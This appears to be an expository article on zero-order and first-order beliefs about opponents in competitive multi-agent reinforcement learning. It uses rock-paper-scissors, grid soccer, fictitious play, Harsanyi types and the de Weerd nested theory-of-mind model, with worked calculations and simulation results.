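# Zero-Order and First-Order Beliefs About Rival Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

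## Repeated competitive games and the problem of a changing opponent

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error while other programs act, and often learn, in the same environment. In its competitive branch, two programs play the same game repeatedly, and whatever one gains the other loses. By convention, the program whose reasoning is under discussion is called the agent, and its rival is called the opponent. The agent benefits from an accurate estimate of how the opponent will play, called a zero-order belief. It can benefit further from a first-order belief, an estimate of how the opponent expects the agent to play. Each belief is a set of probabilities that the agent stores and revises. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm called Bayes-ToMoP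 that keeps both kinds of belief.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Most of the basic ideas already appear in rock-paper-scissors. Two players choose at the same moment. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, rock beats scissors, and matching choices tie. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the agent's payoffs are these:

| Agent plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
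|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent receives the same numbers with the sign reversed, so the two players' payoffs always add up to zero and the game is zero-sum.

A player can settle on one action or choose at random with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Rock then earns the agent $s - p$ per round on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. Similarly, paper earns $r - s$ and scissors earns $p - r$. A best response is whatever earns the most against a given opponent strategy. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns 0.25 a round, rock earns nothing and scissors loses 0.25, so paper is the best response.

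A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. The agent's average payoffs from rock, paper and scissors, $s - p$, $r - s$ and $p - r$, always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the agent can profit from it. All three are zero only when the opponent plays the three actions equally often.

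Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't exploit weak opponents. Each column of the table adds up to zero, so an agent that chooses uniformly at random averages zero against any opponent, even one that always plays rock. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, report that the random strategy earned only an average score in programming competitions for rock-paper-scissors. The champion in 2000 searched for regularities in its rivals' play and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it. Such regularities are common because people and many programs are poor at producing random sequences. Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Population-Based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, assembled 43 tournament entries, some of them intentionally weak. The learning methods of that time found good counter-strategies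 to them but still lost to the strongest entries.

Exploitation also carries a risk that random play avoids. An agent that switches to paper to beat rock becomes predictable itself, and an opponent that notices will switch to scissors.

### Policies for games with many states

Most competitive tasks involve a sequence of decisions. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) brought a model of such tasks from game theory into machine learning. This model, called a Markov game or stochastic game, has a set of states and a set of actions for each player. After both players act, a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and each player receives a reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The opponent's policy is also called its strategy. An episode is one complete run of the game, and the return is the total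 reward a player collects in it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Rock-paper-scissors is a Markov game with one state, and a mixed strategy is a policy for it. The definitions of best response and Nash equilibrium still apply, with expected return replacing the payoff from a single round.

Grid soccer is the usual example. In Littman's version, two players stand on a four-by-five board, and one of them has the ball. Each turn, both choose to stand still or move north, south, east or west, and the game carries out their moves in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player ends up with the ball. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point. The game has 760 states, because the two players can occupy any two different squares of the 20 and either can have the ball. A deterministic policy picks one of five actions in each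 state, so there are $5^{760}$ possible policies, a number with more than 500 digits.

No agent can hold a separate probability for every possible opponent policy. Yang and colleagues used a seven-by-seven board, on which possession switches when the players move to the same square and a game without a goal ends in a tie after 50 steps. They wrote just six policies for the opponent, which differ in the direction of approach to the goal. Working out which of six known policies a rival is following is a far smaller problem than predicting its move in every state, but this approach depends on the rival's actual policy being one of the six.

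In soccer, as in rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. Littman trained two soccer policies with Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. One trained against a player that moved at random and the other against a second Q-learner. Littman trained two more policies in the same way with minimax-Q, a variant that chooses actions based on the opponent's most damaging reply and can learn to randomise. All four policies won more than 99% of their games against a random player. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies could not score against their challengers. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games, below the 50% that Littman expected from a fully trained policy.

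Freezing the policies made the test harsh. In his 2019 *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman agreed with critics that separating training from testing was awkward, since an agent that keeps learning could correct an exploitable habit. But if both players keep learning, neither has a fixed opposing policy to learn about.

### The moving target

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same chances of each outcome. An opponent with a fixed policy, even a random one, satisfies this assumption. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that the agent can treat such an opponent as part of the environment, so single-agent algorithms are enough. They are no longer enough when the opponent changes its policy. The agent's expected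 return depends on both policies, so its best response changes with the opponent's policy. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), the agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the rules of the game do not, and this invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

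Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the problem of a changing opponent. Paper is the best response to a player that always chooses rock, but only until that player learns something new. An agent that plays the action with the highest average recorded payoff can be slow to adapt to such a change. Suppose it has won 100 rounds with paper against an opponent that always played rock, and its recorded average for rock is zero because rock ties with rock. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, paper loses every round, but its average does not fall to rock's average of zero until the agent has lost 100 times.

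A learner can shorten the delay by giving recent results more weight. If each new payoff moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that payoff, the agent abandons paper after seven losses. However, the estimates then never settle down, even against an opponent that plays randomly from a fixed policy. The usual conditions for convergence require a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, which would make the learner slower and slower to respond to a changing opponent.

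Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms by how they handle a changing opponent. The simplest ignore the problem, and others forget old data. More elaborate ones prepare for particular kinds of opponent or learn an explicit model of the one they face. The most sophisticated allow for the possibility that the opponent is modelling them too. This possibility matters in competitive games because a rival often changes its policy in response to what the agent has been doing. In the example above, the opponent had good reason to switch to scissors because the agent had played paper 100 times in a row.

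### Estimating what the opponent will do

An agent that models its opponent needs a way to turn observations into probabilities. Bayes' rule is the standard one. If $j$ is a candidate strategy and $x$ is what the agent has just observed, then

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid j)\,P(j)}{\sum_{j'} P(x \mid j')\,P(j')}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability the agent assigned $j$ before the observation, and $P(x \mid j)$ is the probability of observing $x$ if the opponent is using $j$. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

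Suppose the agent knows that its opponent is one of two types. A "rock-lover" plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. A "scissors-lover" plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. The agent initially assigns each type a probability of 50%, then sees the opponent play rock. The probability that the opponent is a rock-lover rises to $\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.75$. Weighting the two types by 75% and 25%, the agent now predicts rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.2 and scissors with 0.3. Its best response is paper, for an expected gain of 0.2 a round.

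The agent could make a useful prediction after a single observation because it already knew how each candidate type plays. But the calculation assumes that the opponent's type is fixed. Each rock triples the odds in favour of the rock-lover, and each scissors divides them by three. If the opponent switches to the other type after playing rock 40 more times than scissors, it must then play scissors 40 more times than rock before the two types look equally likely again. An algorithm has to add something to Bayes' rule to notice a switch quickly.

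Fictitious play is simpler still and needs no list of candidates. The agent counts how often the opponent has played each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. With counts of five rocks, three papers and two scissors, paper would have earned 3 points over the ten rounds, rock −1 and scissors −2, so the agent plays paper. George Brown suggested the method in 1951 as a way of solving games. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that if both players use it in a zero-sum game, their long-run frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria.

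In fictitious play, the players' action frequencies may take a very long time to approach equilibrium. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) measures the distance from equilibrium by how much the players could still gain by switching to best responses. In rock-paper-scissors, that gap shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The paper proves that convergence can be arbitrarily slow in other zero-sum games, including one with 20 actions per player where each halving takes sixteen times as many rounds. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some zero-sum games with a whole region of equilibria, the frequencies approach the region but can never converge to a single point in it.

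In a live contest, round-by-round play matters more than the limit, and fictitious play has obvious weaknesses from round to round. Against the opponent that plays rock 100 times and then scissors, it keeps choosing paper until it has seen scissors 50 times. This delay is half that of the agent that averaged its own payoffs, because each scissors counts both against paper and in favour of rock, but the fictitious player still loses 50 rounds. When two fictitious players play rock-paper-scissors against each other, they repeat one action for a long run before moving to the next. In the trajectory that Abernethy and colleagues trace, each run is one round longer than the run before. The next move becomes increasingly easy to guess, even though the overall frequencies look increasingly random.

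An opponent that knows the method can do much worse damage. A fictitious player's choice depends only on the agent's past actions, and the agent knows those perfectly well. It can therefore run the same calculation, find out what is coming and play the action that beats it:

| Agent's past rocks, papers, scissors | Fictitious player chooses | Agent chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | any action (all tied) | rock | uncertain |
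| 1, 0, 0 | paper | scissors | agent wins |
| 1, 0, 1 | rock | paper | agent wins |
| 1, 1, 1 | any action (all tied) | rock | uncertain, and the cycle repeats |

If the fictitious player breaks ties at random, the uncertain rounds average out to zero and the agent gains two points in every three rounds. The agent's record still shows rock, paper and scissors in equal numbers, as if it were playing the equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) describes this vulnerability in terms of regret, the shortfall from the best single action in hindsight. When two identical fictitious players start from the same position in rock-paper-scissors, their regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Against an arbitrary opponent, a fictitious player's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does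 in the table, where the fictitious player would have broken even with any constant action.

Counting an opponent's actions also requires the agent to see them. Yang and colleagues note that it often cannot, and that Bayes' rule can use other signals, such as the agent's rewards. They therefore regard Bayesian policy reuse, on which their algorithm builds, as a generalisation of fictitious play. An opponent that uses Bayesian policy reuse is vulnerable to the same kind of attack if the agent can reconstruct its beliefs.

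In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, even though these can't be observed directly, and to use them to predict what others will do. People also apply it recursively. In an example from de Weerd and colleagues, someone understands that Alice does not know that Bob knows about the surprise party she is planning for him.

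## What zero-order and first-order beliefs are

A zero-order belief is an agent's probability distribution over what its opponent will do, and a first-order belief is the agent's estimate of the opponent's distribution over what the agent will do.

In the model of de Weerd and colleagues, both beliefs are about actions. The zero-order belief $b^{(0)}(a_{\text{opp}}; s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to the opponent playing $a_{\text{opp}}$ in state $s$ of the game. The first-order belief $b^{(1)}(a_{\text{self}}; s)$ is the probability the agent thinks the opponent assigns to the agent playing $a_{\text{self}}$ in that state. For each belief, the probabilities sum to one in every state.

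Yang and colleagues replace the actions with policies. The zero-order belief $\beta^{(0)}(j)$ is the probability that the opponent is using policy $j$ from $\mathcal{J}$, the library of policies it might be using. The first-order belief $\beta^{(1)}(\pi)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that the opponent assigns to the agent using policy $\pi$ from its own library $\Pi$.

The attack on a fictitious player shows why an agent might want both kinds of belief. Suppose the agent has played rock and scissors once each, and its opponent has played paper both times. If the agent only counts the opponent's moves, it expects paper again and plays scissors. But the fictitious player now expects rock and scissors with probability 0.5 each, so it will play rock. An agent whose first-order belief matches that expectation can predict this and play paper.

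### Beliefs, intentions and goals

A first-order belief is about the agent's own actions, so it is easy to confuse with the agent's knowledge of its own policy. In the example, the agent has settled on paper, but its first-order belief gives paper a probability of zero because the opponent has never seen the agent play it. Game theorists make the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), the standard assumption is that players are certain of their own strategies. Any distribution over a player's own strategies therefore represents what the other player believes.

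Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, exclude players' beliefs about their own behaviour because they want every belief in the theory to be measurable, at least in principle, through bets. An experimenter can offer a player bets on the opponent's move, and then on how the opponent will bet. A bet on the player's own next move would reveal little, since the player can choose the move that wins it.

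To predict what the opponent will do from a first-order belief, the agent also needs to know the opponent's payoffs and assume something about how the opponent chooses, usually that it plays a best response. The first-order prediction is then the action or policy that would be best for the opponent if it really held the belief the agent attributes to it.

The predicted action also depends on the opponent's payoffs. Suppose two opponents both expect the agent to play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. The first has the usual payoffs, so it expects −0.1 from rock, 0.3 from paper and −0.2 from scissors, and plays paper. The second has a side bet that makes a win with rock worth 5 instead of 1, so it expects $5 \times 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.7$ from rock and plays rock. The correct first-order belief is the same for both opponents, but the agent should play scissors against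 the first and paper against the second. If the agent overlooks the side bet, it will play scissors against both and lose to the second.

De Weerd and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their agents predict the opponent's action by putting themselves in its position, so even slight differences between the two players' valuations can make the prediction wrong. Yang and colleagues' algorithm also needs the opponent's rewards, but in a zero-sum game the agent can work these out from its own.

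### Opponents with no beliefs or false beliefs

An opponent that always plays rock has no expectations about the agent, so a first-order belief has nothing to describe. The agent can still store one, and predictions derived from it can do harm. If the agent has been winning with paper, its first-order belief will lean heavily towards paper, and the first-order prediction will be scissors. An agent that trusted this prediction would switch to rock and start tying with an opponent it had been beating. The zero-order belief would have been enough, since the opponent has played rock every time.

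It is therefore safer to treat a first-order belief as a hypothesis about what the opponent would expect if it were forecasting the agent's play. De Weerd and colleagues' agents don't know in advance whether their opponent is forecasting their play. They weigh the first-order prediction against the zero-order belief, and can learn to ignore the first-order prediction.

Another difficulty is that an opponent's beliefs may be false, and an accurate first-order belief then has to reproduce the mistake. This is routine in hidden-role games such as Avalon, where players try to work out each other's secret roles. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, train agents that estimate the probability each observer assigns to the agent having a given role. After each action, the agent updates this estimate with Bayes' rule, as the observer would. Suppose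 an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is a traitor, and the agent then does something that loyal players do 80% of the time and traitors 20% of the time. The observer's probability that the agent is a traitor should fall to $\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.2$. Even if the agent knows it is a traitor, its estimate of the observer's belief should be 20%.

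The agent can be wrong about what the opponent believes. Suppose it has played rock nine times and then scissors once. An opponent that counts every round expects rock with probability 0.9, while one that remembers only the last round expects scissors. The agent knows what it has played, but it can't tell from that which kind of opponent it is facing. De Weerd and colleagues have each agent assume that the opponent learns at the same speed as it does. They note that the beliefs an agent attributes to its opponent therefore generally differ from the opponent's actual beliefs.

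### How different fields count the orders

The numbering of these beliefs varies between fields. Verbrugge (2009), in *Logic and Social Cognition*, uses the theory-of-mind count, where zero-order reasoning is about facts in the world and each higher order is about reasoning of the order below. In one example, a card puzzle from a talk for children, Ann, Bob and Carol each hold one of three coloured cards and can see only their own. When Bob realises that Carol doesn't know the cards, he is making a first-order attribution. A child in the audience who thinks "Bob knows that Carol doesn't know his card" is making a second-order attribution, because the child is attributing to Bob knowledge about what Carol knows.

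The order of a belief here counts only the beliefs that an agent attributes to someone, not the agent's own. Epistemic game theory, the branch of game theory that studies what players believe about each other, counts the agent's own belief too, so its orders are one higher. Readers can't tell which count a paper uses from the phrase "theory of mind" alone. Sane and colleagues, for example, use "second-order Theory of Mind" for an agent's estimate of what an observer believes about its role, which is a first-order belief in the count used here.

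| Usage | Belief about what the opponent will do | Belief about what the opponent believes about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind models, including de Weerd and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | Zero-order | First-order |
| Epistemic game theory | First-order | Second-order |
| Sane and colleagues | – | Second-order |

The convention here is the one in the first row. Level-k models, which also number their players, count best-response steps instead of nested beliefs.

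### Beliefs about actions and beliefs about policies

A policy specifies actions for every state, so a belief over six soccer policies needs only six numbers. An action-level belief on Littman's board needs 3,800, one for each move in each state. Policy beliefs also generalise better, because evidence from one state can change the agent's expectations in all the others. In the model of de Weerd and colleagues, an agent that sees an action revises its beliefs only for the state in which it occurred.

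An agent can always turn a policy belief into an action belief by averaging over the candidates:

$$b^{(0)}(a; s) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \beta^{(0)}(j)\, j(a \mid s)$$

Here $j(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $j$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$. This is how the agent in the earlier example went from a 75% chance that its rival is a rock-lover to a 50% chance that the rival plays rock.

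The calculation can't be reversed, because different policy beliefs can give the same action belief. Suppose one agent is sure that its opponent chooses between rock and paper by tossing a coin. Another thinks its opponent either always plays rock or always plays paper, and considers the two equally likely. Both agents give rock a 50% chance in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, the first agent still gives rock a 50% chance in the round after that, but the second gives it 100%.

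Policies are harder to observe than actions. In rock-paper-scissors, each player sees the other's action at the end of the round and can check a prediction immediately. The round doesn't reveal the other player's policy, and competitors have good reason to hide theirs, as Yang and colleagues point out. Their agents instead infer an opponent's policy from returns. For each pairing of policies, the agent stores a performance model, which is the probability distribution of returns when those two policies meet. Suppose the agent's current policy wins 90% of episodes against one opponent policy and 40% against another, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A win raises the probability of the first to $\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.4}$, or about 69%. If the agent's policy won equally often against both, the agent would learn nothing about which one it faced, however many episodes it played.

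To update a first-order belief, the agent has to work out what the opponent could have learned from the opponent's own return. Suppose the agent has two attacking policies in soccer, and each beats the opponent's current defence 90% of the time. If the opponent loses and sees only the result, it can't tell which attack it faced. The agent knows which attack it used, but if its first-order belief was evenly split before the episode, that belief should stay evenly split.

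Policy beliefs also assume that the opponent is considering the same policies as the agent. $\beta^{(1)}$ is a distribution over the agent's own library, but the rules of the game don't determine which policies are in it, so the opponent may have quite different ones in mind. Action beliefs don't need this assumption because the rules fix the list of legal actions, and an agent can reasonably suppose that its opponent is considering the same list.

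### Types and the infinite hierarchy

The opponent may also have a belief about the agent's first-order belief, the agent may have a belief about that, and so on, with no obvious stopping point. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, faced this regress when analysing games whose players are unsure about each other's payoffs, available strategies and information. He solved it by giving each player a "type", which stands for everything the player privately knows or believes that matters to the game. Each type comes with a probability distribution over the other players' types. The two opponents with different payoffs for rock would be different types, even though they expect the same play from the agent. Epistemic game theorists later used types to model uncertainty about what the other players will do.

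The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example. Ann chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right. Ann has one possible type and Bob has two. Ann's type assigns these probabilities:

| Bob's type | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that Ann will play up | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gives up 20% and down 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The columns add up to Ann's zero-order belief, which is 90% left and 10% right. The rows show what she thinks Bob believes about her. She thinks he is equally likely to be certain of up or to give it only a 20% chance. The types also determine the infinite sequence of higher-order beliefs, without any more numbers. For example, since Ann has only one type, Bob knows what she believes, so Ann is certain that Bob is certain that she gives left a 90% chance.

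Game theorists can also write the sequence out in full. Let $S_{\text{opp}}$ and $S_{\text{self}}$ be the two players' sets of strategies, and let $\Delta(X)$ be the set of all probability distributions over $X$. In game theory's numbering, a player's first two beliefs are

$$p^1 \in \Delta(S_{\text{opp}}), \qquad p^2 \in \Delta\big(S_{\text{opp}} \times \Delta(S_{\text{self}})\big)$$

Each later belief is a joint distribution over the domain of the previous belief and the opponent's possible beliefs of the previous order. The beliefs must also agree, so $p^2$ has to imply the same probabilities for the opponent's strategies as $p^1$.

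Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, built a formal model of these infinite hierarchies. They showed that a game with Harsanyi's types can capture the whole hierarchy, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain that a complete hierarchy is equivalent to a single distribution over the opponent's strategies and the opponent's own complete hierarchies, so no further layer of beliefs is needed.

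A learning agent's zero-order and first-order beliefs are simplified versions of the first two layers. $\beta^{(0)}$ corresponds directly to $p^1$, with policies as the strategies. $\beta^{(1)}$ contains less information than $p^2$ because it is a single estimate of what the opponent believes, without a record of how unsure the agent is about that estimate. In the example, averaging Bob's two possible beliefs would assign a probability of 60% to up, which neither type of Bob believes.

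Separate beliefs about what the opponent does and what it believes also leave out the connection between the two. Dekel and Siniscalchi show why this connection matters with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and want to match. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and equally likely to be certain that player 1 will choose heads or certain that player 1 will choose tails. Player 2 might be choosing the side it expects from player 1, which is rational, or it might be choosing the opposite side. Player 1's two separate beliefs are consistent with both possibilities, and distinguishing them requires a joint distribution over player 2's choices and beliefs. Learning agents that store the beliefs separately have to assume a connection, usually that the opponent plays a best response to what they think it believes.

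In Harsanyi's original framework, every type has beliefs of every order, so an agent whose beliefs stop after two layers doesn't fit. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* extends the framework to types whose beliefs stop at some finite order, and proves that types can still represent every belief hierarchy, whatever its depth.

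## Nested beliefs about actions: the de Weerd model

De Weerd and colleagues simulated agents whose beliefs stop at a fixed order. A zero-order agent stores only $b^{(0)}$, a first-order agent also stores $b^{(1)}$, and each further order adds another distribution. An agent does not know how deeply its opponent reasons, so it makes a prediction at every order up to its own and learns from experience which predictions to trust.

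### From beliefs to an action

A zero-order agent gives each of its actions a value, which is the total payoff it expects if it takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards:

$$\Phi(a; b, s) = \sum_{a_{\text{opp}}} b(a_{\text{opp}}; s)\Big(u(s, a, a_{\text{opp}}) + \max_{a'} \Phi(a'; b, s')\Big)$$

Here $u$ is the immediate payoff and $s'$ is the state after both players act. The agent plays the action with the highest value. Rock-paper-scissors ends after one action, so the last term disappears and the value is the average payoff. If the agent's zero-order belief assigns probability 0.5 to rock, 0.3 to paper and 0.2 to scissors, it plays paper, which has a value of 0.3.

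A first-order agent starts by taking the opponent's perspective. It puts its first-order belief and the opponent's payoffs into the same formula, and predicts that the opponent will play the action with the highest value. In de Weerd and colleagues' example, the agent thinks the opponent expects rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1. To such an opponent, rock is worth −0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1, so the first-order prediction is paper. This conflicts with the zero-order belief, in which rock is the most likely action.

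The agent settles the conflict with a weight $c_1$ between 0 and 1, its confidence in first-order predictions. If $\hat a$ is the predicted action, the integrated belief is

$$U(b^{(0)}, \hat a, c_1)(a) = (1 - c_1)\,b^{(0)}(a) + c_1\,[a = \hat a]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if $a$ is the predicted action and 0 otherwise. The rule shrinks every zero-order probability by the same factor and gives what is left over to the prediction. With a confidence of 0.9, the example works out as follows:

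| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order belief about the opponent | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First-order belief about the agent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Value to the opponent, given the first-order belief | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated belief about the opponent | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Value to the agent, given the integrated belief | −0.91 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

The agent plays scissors, whereas a zero-order agent with the same forecast would have played paper. With these beliefs, scissors is a better choice than paper whenever the confidence is above one third.

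The result depends heavily on how the agent thinks its opponent chooses. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors* describes an earlier version of the model, in which agents play each action with a probability proportional to its chance of winning. With the same beliefs and confidence, the agent then plays rock 92% of the time. It predicts scissors because an opponent that expects paper with probability 0.5 and rock with probability 0.4 wins slightly more often with scissors than with paper. An opponent that also counts losses would prefer paper, because paper loses only 10% of the time while scissors loses 40% of the time.

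### Learning from each round

After each round, both players see what the other did. The agent moves its zero-order belief towards the opponent's action and its first-order belief towards its own action, since its own actions are what the opponent has been watching. Both updates use the integration rule again, with the observed action in place of the prediction and a fixed learning speed $\lambda$ in place of the confidence:

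$$b(a) \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,b(a) + \lambda\,[a = \text{action played}]$$

This is exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method. The latest action has weight $\lambda$ in the belief, the one before it $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, the one before that $\lambda(1-\lambda)^2$, and so on. Unlike Bayes' rule, exponential smoothing needs no list of candidate strategies. The agent assumes only that recent behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour.

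Smoothing helps the agent respond quickly when its opponent changes strategy. Against the opponent that plays rock 100 times and then switches to scissors, a zero-order agent with a learning speed of 0.1 stops playing paper after four losses, while a fictitious player takes 50. An agent with a learning speed above two thirds always plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move, because the older moves together have too little weight to change its choice.

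Confidence follows the same pattern. It moves towards 1 after a correct first-order prediction and towards 0 after a wrong one:

$$c_1 \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,c_1 + \lambda\,[\text{prediction correct}]$$

The agent's confidence is therefore a running success rate that gives recent rounds more weight, not the probability that the opponent holds beliefs about the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, a third of predictions will be correct against an opponent that plays at random, so the agent's confidence would hover around one third even though the opponent's moves follow no pattern.

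In the worked example, suppose the agent plays scissors, the opponent plays paper as predicted, and the learning speed is 0.6:

| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order belief (rock, paper, scissors) | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.20, 0.72, 0.08 |
| First-order belief (rock, paper, scissors) | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.64 |
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.96 |

De Weerd and colleagues swap the earlier values for rock and paper when they update the first-order belief, so they print 0.20 for rock and 0.16 for paper. The mistake doesn't change the agent's next prediction, which is that the opponent now expects scissors and will play rock, so the agent still plays paper.

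Confidence starts at zero, which means that every agent begins by playing as if it were zero-order. A short match shows how quickly this can change. Suppose a first-order agent meets a zero-order opponent, both have a learning speed of 0.8, both happen to open with rock, and the agent's first prediction is wrong:

| Round | First-order prediction | Opponent plays | Agent plays | Result | Confidence afterwards |
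|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scissors | rock | rock | tie | 0 |
| 2 | paper | paper | paper | tie | 0.8 |
| 3 | scissors | scissors | rock | agent wins | 0.96 |
| 4 | paper | paper | scissors | agent wins | 0.99 |

In round 2 the agent correctly predicts that its opponent will play paper but has no confidence in the prediction, so it plays paper to beat the rock it saw in round 1. From round 3 onwards it acts on its predictions and wins every time. This is the attack on a fictitious player from the start of the subject, but here the agent has learned for itself that the attack works.

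### Second and higher orders

A second-order agent considers that its opponent may be a first-order agent. It stores a third distribution, $b^{(2)}$, which represents what it thinks the opponent believes it expects the opponent to do. To make a second-order prediction, it runs the whole first-order procedure from the opponent's side, with $b^{(1)}$ as the opponent's zero-order belief and $b^{(2)}$ as the opponent's first-order belief. It also needs the opponent's confidence, which it can't observe. De Weerd and colleagues fixed this at 0.8 and report that any value above 0.5 gave results they could not tell apart by eye.

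The agent then applies the integration rule twice. It first mixes the first-order prediction into its zero-order belief, then mixes in the second-order prediction with a separate confidence $c_2$. $c_2$ rises only when the second-order prediction is right and the first-order prediction is wrong. If both are right, it does not change. This restriction makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent and lets a second-order agent fall back on first-order or zero-order play. People may adapt similarly. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge found that participants in a related number game adjusted their depth of reasoning to that of a computer opponent.

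Even-order beliefs are about the opponent's actions and odd-order beliefs are about the agent's own, and each is updated from the actions it is about. Since $b^{(0)}$ and $b^{(2)}$ are updated from the same moves at the same rate, each update multiplies the gap between them by $1-\lambda$. A second-order agent therefore soon thinks that a first-order opponent knows the agent's zero-order belief exactly. Every belief summarizes either the opponent's past moves or the agent's, so the higher orders add no new evidence, only further guesses about how the opponent will react to those moves.

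### What the simulations found

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent against an opponent exactly one order lower, and report that wider gaps gave similar results. They varied both players' learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, which makes 2,601 combinations for each pairing. They used four games:

- ordinary rock-paper-scissors
- elemental rock-paper-scissors, which has five actions, each of which beats one other, loses to one other and ties with the remaining two
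- rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, also with five actions, each of which beats two others and loses to two others
- Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one per round for five rounds, with the higher bid winning the round.

For each combination of speeds in the first three games, the agents played 500 trials of 20 games. In Limited Bidding they played 50 trials of 50 games per combination, for a total of about 6.5 million games per pairing. The forward-looking term in the value function matters in Limited Bidding because each token can be used only once, so a player who bids the 5 early is weaker later. Equilibrium play in all four games is random and earns zero on average, so any positive score comes from exploiting the opponent.

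| Game | First order against zero | Second against first | Third against second | Fourth against third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Wins by slightly less | Small advantage | The faster learner wins |
| Elemental | Wins | Wins | Small advantage | The faster learner wins |
| Lizard-Spock | Mostly wins, by less | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.7 | Does poorly against fast learners | Very small advantage |
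| Limited Bidding | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.08 | Wins if its learning speed is above 0.12 | Barely ahead | No advantage |

In rock-paper-scissors, a first-order agent wins almost every round when both players learn quickly, as in the short match above. It does less well against a slow-learning zero-order opponent, whose belief becomes nearly uniform when play is unpredictable. Tiny differences in that belief then decide the opponent's next move, and the agent has trouble reproducing them. Third-order reasoning adds much less. Averaged over each trial, a third-order agent scores above 0.5 per game only against an opponent that doesn't learn, and a fast-learning third-order agent can even lose to a slow-learning second-order opponent.

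The elemental game tested whether these diminishing returns arose from having too few actions. With only three, agents of different orders will often make the same prediction by chance. Having five actions helped the third-order agent against opponents that never learn, but its advantage over second-order opponents that do learn remained small.

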